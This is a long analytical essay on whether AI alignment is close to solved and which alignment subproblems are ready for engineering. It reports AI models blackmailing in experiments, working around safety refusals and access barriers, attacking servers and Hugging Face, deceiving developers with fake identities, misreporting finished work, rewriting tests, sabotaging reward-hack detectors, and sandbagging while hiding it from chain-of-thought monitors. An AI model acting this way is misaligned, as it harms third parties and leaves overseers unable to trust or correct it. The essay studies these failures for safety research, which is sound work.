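Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving results, were lying, cheating on programming tests and blackmailing people in experiments. By the end of the year, Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in the company's own tests. Fairly simple additions to their training had reduced blackmail and similar behavior to almost nothing.

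Leike calls this work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He thinks the harder problem, aligning systems whose actions people cannot follow, is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress and does not really know why. His optimism depends on a plan to build AI systems that can take over alignment research while people can still check their work.

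His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's alignment methods, is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. If developers only had to remove bad behavior that is easy to detect, he would rate the problem "trivial" or "steam engine" and expect them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be "Apollo", because researchers have not yet faced the difficulties that led people to expect alignment to be hard.

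One of these difficulties is the lack of ground truth, meaning a trustworthy answer to check a result against. Once a system does work too complex for people to follow, they can't tell which of its actions were mistakes or deceptions. The other difficulty is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons. At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three ways this could go wrong.

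| How a model might become misaligned | Hubinger's estimate in 2024 | Experience by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text gives it harmful goals of its own | 5–10% | This has not happened, and he now says 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a harmful character it learned from text | 10–15% | This has happened, but in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks, such as running a business, favors models that seek money and power | 20–25% | Developers have done too little of this training to tell |

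The reassuring evidence therefore mostly concerns the risks Hubinger considered smaller. The gun-type plutonium bomb also looked sound until Los Alamos tested plutonium from a reactor. Physicists could measure the problem once they had that material, but a sufficiently capable AI system might hide its faults from the people testing it.

Hubinger expects harmful characters to become harder to detect as models improve. He thinks today's models often imitate crude villains from fiction, while stronger ones could imitate how they predict a superintelligent AI would behave. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his essay replies that these characters come from human writing and so will stay at about human level. This addresses only part of Hubinger's concern, because he also expects heavy training on long tasks to produce behavior that goes beyond imitating any character. *If AI alignment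 is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes his confidence about the easy case, arguing that governments and developers do not yet take the risk seriously enough to succeed even in that case.

Anthropic has an interest in both parts of this message because it sells models that customers need to trust and presents itself as taking the remaining danger seriously. Hubinger's essay is somewhat better evidence than a public statement because he first wrote it for colleagues.

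### A missing theory

Pachocki comes closest to calling the science immature in the sense defined earlier. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI can train a model to behave well in the situations it tests, but cannot calculate how the model will behave in very different ones. He therefore thinks being able to check alignment methods by experiment is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

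OpenAI could benefit from this view, because it gives the company a reason to build stronger AI. But Pachocki also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep expanding its systems at full speed for much longer, which a company selling those systems has little to gain from admitting. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common.

According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shapes structures inside the network, which determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers control the data and observe the behavior, but only partly understand what happens in between. The paper therefore calls for new theory, starting with a mathematical account of how learning systems settle on one internal solution rather than another.

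Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the gap is much wider. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and both have long argued that alignment is very hard. Soares has argued that AI researchers once tried to understand how minds work, then found that they could make progress by training huge networks without understanding them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the present state of the field to alchemy.

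Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. What they lack is a "Textbook From The Future" containing the simple methods that really work. His example is the activation function, a small formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid. During training, a correction has to pass back through every layer of the network, and each sigmoid multiplies it by at most 1/4. After ten layers, ignoring other factors, the most that can remain is

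(1/4)^10 ≈ 0.000001

A simpler formula, max(*x*, 0), passes the correction on at full strength whenever *x* is positive. Researchers took decades to find and adopt it, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good method can be easy to state and slow to discover. He fears that developers will align the first dangerous AI with methods as fragile as the sigmoid, and will not get a second attempt. But networks with sigmoids did work, though less well, and researchers found the better formula by experimenting with them.

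Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticizes the book's central argument. He argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers would then need to predict its behavior only in those situations, which is a smaller task than building a science of artificial minds. But nobody can safely stage the most important situations, in which an AI could seize power and get away with it. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay before he joined, as he notes in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

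Others doubt that alignment needs much theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and intuition, and predicts that progress in alignment will come the same way. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why airplanes crash. Engineers find a fault such as metal fatigue, order inspections, and move on to the next fault.

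Scott Alexander replies to Decker with a story, *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Slow, dim demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he behaves well. They then plan to make a million copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. The demons could learn very little about what the copies would do from Decker's obedience while he was weak. The story shows how the comparison with aviation could fail, because an AI might behave well just to pass a test, which metal cannot do. Aviation engineers also had a theory of flight. Apollo's F-1 engine is a better example of success without a full theory, but its designers could trigger the dangerous fault at will.

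### Objections to the question

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to ask how close anyone is to "solving" alignment. The philosophers Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen and Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum make this case in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, published in *Mind & Language*. Besides the assumptions already mentioned, they question whether alignment is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, as gold does. If it is only a label for many loosely related properties, a discovery about one may not help with the others. "Cancer" was a label of this sort, which caused problems for the campaigners of 1969. In a separate manuscript, however, Dung argues that some strands of experimental alignment research are unified enough for philosophers of science to study.

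A good reply to Friederich and Dung is that a program can set a useful target without a natural category or an all-or-nothing goal. The Human Genome Project, for example, aimed to sequence a set share of the genome within a set error rate. Developers could also choose an acceptable rate of failure, although that rate would be much harder to measure.

Their warning that framing alignment as a single solvable problem encourages haste is also open to doubt, because people can accept that framing and still want AI to slow down. For example, Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute demanding that all AI development stop until somebody solves the alignment problem.

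Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, goes further than Friederich and Dung. Besides denying that anyone can guarantee alignment in general, he argues that it is poorly defined and that achieving it would not make society safe.

In defining alignment, Großmann wants to judge an AI system against intentions fixed in advance rather than by its results. Suppose a system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would have been delighted, but if transformers later did great harm, people who judge by results would have to call the system misaligned after all. Intentions are hard to fix in advance, though, because people's values conflict and change, and AI itself may change them further. One reply, from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come out of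 a fair process. Großmann answers that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Another of his arguments against general guarantees is that rare failures add up. If a model failed once in a million uses and people used it a billion times a day (invented figures), it would fail a thousand times a day. He also doubts that good behavior by individual systems carries over to groups. In one experiment he describes, organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that no such study has shown that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with.

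The best reply to Großmann is that few technologies come with the guarantee he finds missing. No procedure can check every possible computer program, yet engineers verify particular programs that they have written to be checkable. An alignment research program could likewise aim only to keep a certain kind of system within set limits for a certain use, which is the sort of narrow goal Großmann accepts. A commenter on *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* separates the technical problem of making an AI follow someone's aims from the question of whose aims it should follow. This distinction answers many of the worries about values, but not those about rare failures and groups of agents.

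### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI has come closer than most organizations to a crash program on alignment. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AI in four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

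The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power.

Superalignment cannot show whether a crash program on alignment would fail for lack of mature science, because it ended early and apparently never received its main resource, computing power. American fusion research leaves a similar uncertainty. Superalignment is better evidence that an alignment program may struggle inside a company whose products need the same computers.

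The team's deadline would have fallen in July 2027. In January 2026 Leike still considered the central problem unsolved, and Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever at OpenAI, said in September that no laboratory had done enough. Four years now looks too short, though a team with its full share of computing power might have got further. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks effort makes a large difference. He told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, even though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He has estimated that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent.

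### Surveys

In late 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, far more people than the handful whose essays dominate the debate. Of those who answered a question about one version of the alignment problem, 57 percent thought that problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Most of them did not specialize in alignment, and they answered before nearly all the progress that Leike describes.

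In a smaller 2024 survey by the company AE Studio, few alignment researchers thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before anyone built AGI. But people who choose to work on a problem tend to think it needs more work, and those who change their minds may leave, as Garriga-Alonso did.

These answers are about difficulty and timing, so they do not show whether the science is mature. A survey would be more useful if researchers listed the remaining steps and said how they would use ten times as many staff. If the lists largely matched, alignment would look more like an engineering problem. But the lists could also match because everyone had made the same mistake, so researchers would need to say what result would show that a step had failed.

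## Which alignment subproblems are ready for engineering

Measured results are better evidence than opinion of which parts of alignment could benefit from a large, scheduled effort. Four tests apply to each part.

- *Trusted measure*: does a score track what developers care about, even if a model is trying to look good?
- *Ground truth*: can someone establish the right answer independently of the model, at least in some cases?
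- *Prediction*: can developers tell before training how a change will affect the result?
- *Steady gains*: has more work brought more progress on the same measure, several times in a row?

The prediction test comes from the definition of mature science. The other three tests check whether trial and error can work without prediction, as it did for the F-1 engine. A subproblem that passes those three can use a large staff, even if nobody can reliably predict what the next training run will produce.

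### Correcting detectable bad behavior

Developers can often recognize bad behavior when they see it, such as a model blackmailing someone or lying about finished work. Their task is to find such behavior and train it away. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes automated auditing, Anthropic's main measure. An AI agent puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

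By that measure, Anthropic's models improved twice between May and November 2025. Blackmail nearly disappeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. This took only some example answers, training scenarios and synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

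| Behavior in OpenAI's tests | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes harm in office software, such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misbehaves seriously in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

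OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it cannot have trained the model to pass them. The last row compares 73 serious cases with 34 in 54,218 tasks, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less reassuring result. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. These figures count completed attacks, so part of the rise may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. Clearer instructions greatly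 reduced the behavior. In one comparison, explicitly ruling out internet use cut it from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

Still, OpenAI's test with an off-limits server and AISI's test with an open internet connection present nearly the same temptation, but they rank the models in opposite orders. A developer who had run only one test would have wrongly predicted the ranking on the other.

### Two checks from 2026

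In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. This bad behavior was detectable, since anyone reading the logs could see that it was wrong. But of the limits OpenAI had taught them in other settings, the agents reliably kept only the one against tricking people, so removing a fault from the situations developers test does not remove it everywhere.

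The rule that the July agents kept did not prove reliable either. In AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes invented fake identities to deceive software developers.

OpenAI then turned the accident into a test, as an engineer would. This is the off-limits server test in the table. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the test. Astra never attacked the server, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI warns that a test with two planted targets gives limited evidence about other tasks.

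The other check is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In a Wall Street Journal story that Mint ran as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had regressed. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission. It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets hard. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting through difficulty.

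The tests exposed the fault before the public had the model. But the gains in alignment were not steady, since within weeks OpenAI's best-aligned model had a less aligned successor. OpenAI evidently had not predicted the regression, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company still had to find the cause. OpenAI plans to keep the base model and reward better behavior in further training. If that works within a few months, the episode will look like an ordinary engineering setback.

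### Models that recognize tests

All these measures weaken if a model can tell a test from real use. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious cases than Sol, so awareness that the models put into words does not explain the improvement.

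In tests by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, Astra mentioned being in a test much more often, in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In one scenario Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo Research nevertheless concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

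Simple arithmetic shows when recognition matters. Suppose a model always behaves well in the share *a* of tests that it recognizes. Then

rate of misbehavior when unaware = observed rate / (1 − *a*)

If Astra recognized half of the 10,000 runs as tests, its true rate would be 0.34 percent instead of 0.17, which is a small change. If it recognized 99 percent of them, the rate would be 17 percent. Researchers cannot easily tell these cases apart, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

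Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be fake, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt. But AISI points out that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly concluded that their surroundings were simulated.

Developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic removed training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The final model was less suspicious and better behaved, and Leike thinks test recognition explains little of Anthropic's progress. But Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, so reading about tests may raise a model's score.

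### Reward hacking and how it spreads

A model rewarded when its program passes tests may learn to rewrite the tests. This is reward hacking, and it is fairly easy to measure in programming. Researchers can set a task that is impossible to complete honestly, so any apparent success suggests that the model cheated.

More worryingly, cheating can spread into other behavior. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

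Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions fixed the model's behavior in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared, presumably because the model no longer learned to connect cheating with being a system that breaks rules.

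This is good progress by the four tests. Researchers could produce the fault deliberately, measure it and compare fixes, much as Rocketdyne did with bombs in a running engine. But the spread surprised them, and their progress depended on having tasks where they could detect cheating. In work without reliable checks, developers again have to reward a stand-in for what they want. Großmann cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues showing that this can reduce performance on the true objective unless strong conditions hold.

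### Scalable oversight

Experiments on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors usually measure success by *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns introduced in 2023. A weak model stands in for human supervisors, and a stronger one for the system they supervise.

1. Test the weak model. Suppose it answers 60 percent of questions correctly.
2. Train the strong model on the correct answers and test it. Suppose it gets 90 percent, which is the ceiling.
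3. Train a fresh copy of the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. Suppose it gets 78 percent.

PGR = (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not reduce the strong model's performance. In the 2023 experiments, the strong model typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, but only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

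PGR gives researchers a clear number to improve, and Leike counts it among the ways they have made alignment progress measurable. But they need the correct answers to find the ceiling, so they can calculate PGR only on tasks where they could have managed without the weak supervisor. PGR also treats all errors alike, so a method that scores 0.95 could still leave exactly the errors that a deceptive system would exploit. And it is unstable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. If the weak model in the example had scored 88 percent, one extra point for the strong model would have changed PGR by 0.5.

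The work that matters most may have no agreed answers. It consists of "fuzzy" tasks, such as judging whether a research idea is promising, and Leike's team stalled on these in 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning don't help with them. Nobody can tell yet whether he is right. If he is, the team needs better test problems, but otherwise it may need a new idea.

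Researchers even disagree about whether they have reached the hard part of alignment. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that AI has arguably outgrown reliable human supervision, yet alignment keeps improving because models can monitor other models. He adds that this depends on the models not scheming or colluding with one another. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks people can still understand what models do and need help only because there is so much to read. Both could be right, since Barak is asking whether human supervision scales and Hubinger is asking whether any single action is beyond human understanding.

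### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. In a typical experiment, they look for a pattern of activity that appears when a model processes a particular idea, such as that it is being tested. They then strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic used methods like these to estimate how much its test results changed because the model recognized it was being tested.

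Hubinger thinks interpretability might keep working when observing behavior no longer does. A more capable model can act better during a test, but it is not clear that it can avoid thinking about the test while doing so.

Claims about what a model is thinking are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by planting a fault in a model. In 2025 an Anthropic group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored it, and challenged four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

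That is encouraging, but the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Pachocki compares the field to neuroscience, in which researchers can explain small mechanisms but cannot fully explain the brain. Interpretability researchers have working tools but no agreed measure of how much of a model those tools reveal, so a manager could not say how far doubling the budget would advance the field.

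### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that its models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from several competing companies, calls the method "a new and fragile opportunity". An expert told Fortune that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened in the Hugging Face break-in (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026).

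This subproblem has some of the best measures in alignment. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released most of the tests that OpenAI uses. In one kind of test, researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. The researchers know whether it did, so they can check the monitor's verdict. The score is the share of changed answers that the monitor flags times the share of unchanged answers that it clears. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the changed answers and clears 80 percent of the unchanged ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

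The measures show that monitoring models' reasoning is becoming less effective. In an earlier study, OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but Astra's is harder to monitor.

- It often writes less, and can do much more without writing anything.
- It can control what it writes. Asked to follow an odd rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, it complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.
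- It sometimes hides things unprompted. OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote less, and the monitor missed some attacks that it had otherwise always caught.
- It can underperform on purpose without being obvious. When OpenAI asked it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The figure for Sol was nearly 100 percent.

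Most of these results come from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on the server. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that require long reasoning may still be visible. But deliberate underperformance leaves little trace in a model's actions, and it would corrupt the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe.

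OpenAI does not know why Astra controls its reasoning so much better, but it is "quite confident" that the cause is not a change in the model's design. A critic doubts this in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, because Astra reportedly passes information through the same layers several times, which lets it do more work before writing anything.

Monitoring a model's reasoning resembles malaria control, where a method that worked became less effective as mosquitoes adapted. Großmann cites research showing that training a model against such a monitor can teach the model concealment, so careless use could speed the method's decline. More staff can measure the decline precisely, but nobody has yet shown how to reverse it.

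### Predicting generalization

Astra's good results on tests that OpenAI wrote after training are evidence that its training carried over to new situations, but not that anyone could have predicted this. OpenAI found out by running the tests, and later results from AISI's simulations and from GPT-6.1 Astra were different.

Pachocki describes two main ways of training for good behavior, each with a known weakness. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Or they can start with data full of examples of good behavior, so that the model begins with decent habits, but hard training toward difficult goals can then teach it to rationalize forbidden steps. Knowing these weaknesses is not enough to calculate when either will cause a failure.

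Hubinger suggests studying models with planted faults, where researchers can check their predictions, and tracing which training examples produce which behavior. With little extra work, a developer could also test its own predictions by publishing a range for each result before a training run, such as "this model will work around warnings in 10 to 25 percent of cases", and later counting how many results fell inside. Developers already predict a model's average error this way. If they could do the same for behavior over several generations of models, generalization would start to look like mature science. For now, it is the subproblem of the seven that is most clearly scientific rather than engineering.

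### What proof can and cannot offer

A mathematical proof that a model will always behave well would make prediction unnecessary. Großmann collects several results showing that no general method can supply such a proof. For ordinary feed-forward networks, no known method can check even simple properties quickly in every case. For systems that can run any program, no method can always give the right answer. No finite number of tests can certify behavior over an unlimited range of inputs.

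Even a small network can be hard to check. In a common kind of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 units has 2^300 possible on/off patterns, or about 10^90. In the worst case, a checker may have to consider a huge number of them.

But these results are about the worst case. In the 2017 paper that proved one of them, Guy Katz and colleagues also verified safety properties of networks with 300 units, from a prototype drone collision-avoidance system. Their method could rule out most patterns without examining them. Großmann agrees that the theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Today's language models are many millions of times larger than the drone networks, though, and nobody can write "behaves well" as a formula.

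Testing can still support weaker claims. If a type of failure never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI found no cases at its highest severity level in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, which suggests a rate below about 1 in 18,000. That bound applies only to similar tasks, and only if the monitor would have detected such a case.

### Deciding what to align a system to

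OpenAI counts it as a failure when a model works around an access barrier to finish a task, but some users would call that initiative. Whether the model should do this is a choice that experiments can't settle.

Großmann lists five possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict, and he cites evidence that improving alignment with one can worsen it with another. Combining the wishes of many people adds a problem familiar from voting theory. If three equal groups rank three ways of handling a risky request, majorities can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

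| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Refuse | Warn, then help | Help |
| Group 2 | Warn, then help | Help | Refuse |
| Group 3 | Help | Refuse | Warn, then help |

Of three groups, two prefer refusing over warning, two prefer warning over helping, and two prefer helping over refusing. Whatever the developer chooses, a majority would rather have something else. More research cannot remove this conflict, but a vote or a regulator can settle it by an agreed procedure.

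Once somebody has chosen how models should behave, writing that choice down and checking whether models follow it is much closer to engineering. Barak reports that models have become better at following written specifications as they have become more capable. Making the choice is a political problem rather than a scientific one, and more money cannot speed it up.

### Where reasonable sorters would disagree

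| Subproblem | Trusted measure | Ground truth | Prediction | Steady gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable bad behavior | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Reward hacking | Where software can check the work | Where software can check the work | No | Mostly |
| Scalable oversight | Partly | Only in practice problems | No | Not on fuzzy tasks |
| Interpretability | No | Only for planted faults | No | Some |
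| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | No, recent losses |
| Generalization | Partly | Yes, after the fact | No | Unclear |
| Choosing a target | No | No | Does not apply | No |
| Following a written target | Partly | Where the rules are clear | No | Mostly |

The first row is the most disputable. Someone who gives more weight to AISI's results than to OpenAI's could argue that developers are correcting behavior only in the tests they run, that the real task is generalization, and that very little of alignment is therefore ready for engineering. The opposing argument is that every failure so far, including the Hugging Face break-in, became a new test that the next model passed, and that aviation became safe the same way. If this second view is right, new kinds of failure should become rarer with each model, whereas the first view predicts that they will continue at about the same rate. One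 summer of incidents is too short a record to decide between them.

Written reasoning seems closer to open science than to engineering because OpenAI cannot yet explain the main change it has measured. But its problems are easy to state, divide and measure, so a manager could fairly call it engineering that is going badly. If researchers find a cause in the training process, it could become an engineering problem within months.

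Barak would probably put more of alignment under engineering. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiment with more computing power, rather than from one missing clever idea. He also thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Even a subproblem that is ready for engineering can therefore be finished too late.

| Subproblem | Verdict | Main reason | What would change it |
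|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting detectable bad behavior | Ready, with doubts about the tests | Simple training changes have repeatedly reduced known faults | Outside tests that keep contradicting developers' own, or models that recognize nearly every test |
| Reward hacking and its spread | Ready where software can check the work | Researchers can produce the fault and compare cures | Cheating that checks cannot catch, or cures that fail on stronger models |
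| Scalable oversight | Mixed | PGR works on practice problems, but work on fuzzy tasks has stalled | Steady gains on fuzzy tasks that experts later confirm |
| Interpretability | Mostly open science | It can help find planted faults, but nobody knows how much it misses | Repeated success at finding natural faults before they show in behavior |
| Reading written reasoning | Measurable but getting worse | Astra reveals less and controls more of what it writes | A training method that restores visibility and lasts for several generations of models |
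| Predicting generalization | Open science | Developers learn how a model behaves by testing it afterwards | Published forecasts of behavior that prove accurate for new models |
| Deciding and specifying the target | Choosing is political; checking compliance is partly ready | People's aims conflict, but developers can test clear written rules | An accepted procedure for choosing, and rules precise enough that judges agree on violations |

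## Whether automated researchers can speed up open science

Earlier crash programs could buy factories and test stands, but they had to hire scientists from a limited supply, as the Human Genome Project found. Alignment may differ because AI agents now do some of the research. If they do it well, a developer can get more research labor by renting more computers, and may get more discoveries too.

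Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, put the cost of one automated researcher at about $22 an hour, including computing. They suggest that thousands of them could compress months of human research into hours. That could only be true of work that can be divided among them. A training run in their experiments took up to two hours, so in an afternoon a thousand agents could try a thousand ideas but build on one another's results only two or three times.

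### The plan

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, instead of looking for a permanent solution directly. OpenAI assumed that checking such research is much easier than producing it. It also expected a system with human-level skill in the relevant fields to be easier to align than a much smarter one, but admitted that even the weakest useful system might be too dangerous.

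Jan Leike, who co-wrote the plan, took it to the Superalignment team and then to Anthropic. *Alignment is not solved* argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, developers need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Leike thinks they could check its work because it would be in their own field. He reasons that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, so can the model, but this leaves open how long the model would take.

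In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, this implies they thought the tools raised output per person by 11 to 33 percent, which is far from replacing researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company now has, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

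Evan Hubinger calls the plan "very good" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he thinks people still have to work on the hardest problems themselves. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those problems first, and people who have not studied them could not tell how well the automated researcher was doing.

### Research that a score can judge

Wen's team had agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Researchers measure success on this problem by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two of the team's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people were adjusting old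 ones. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a broader set of problems, ten known faults that included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again.

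The researchers scored each benchmark much like PGR, by the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one that a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of the shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90, 40 and 60 percent of three gaps would score (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.6. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on a single test. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

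According to Anthropic, the agents improved the scores for all ten faults, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For every fault, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field proposed 30 methods covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

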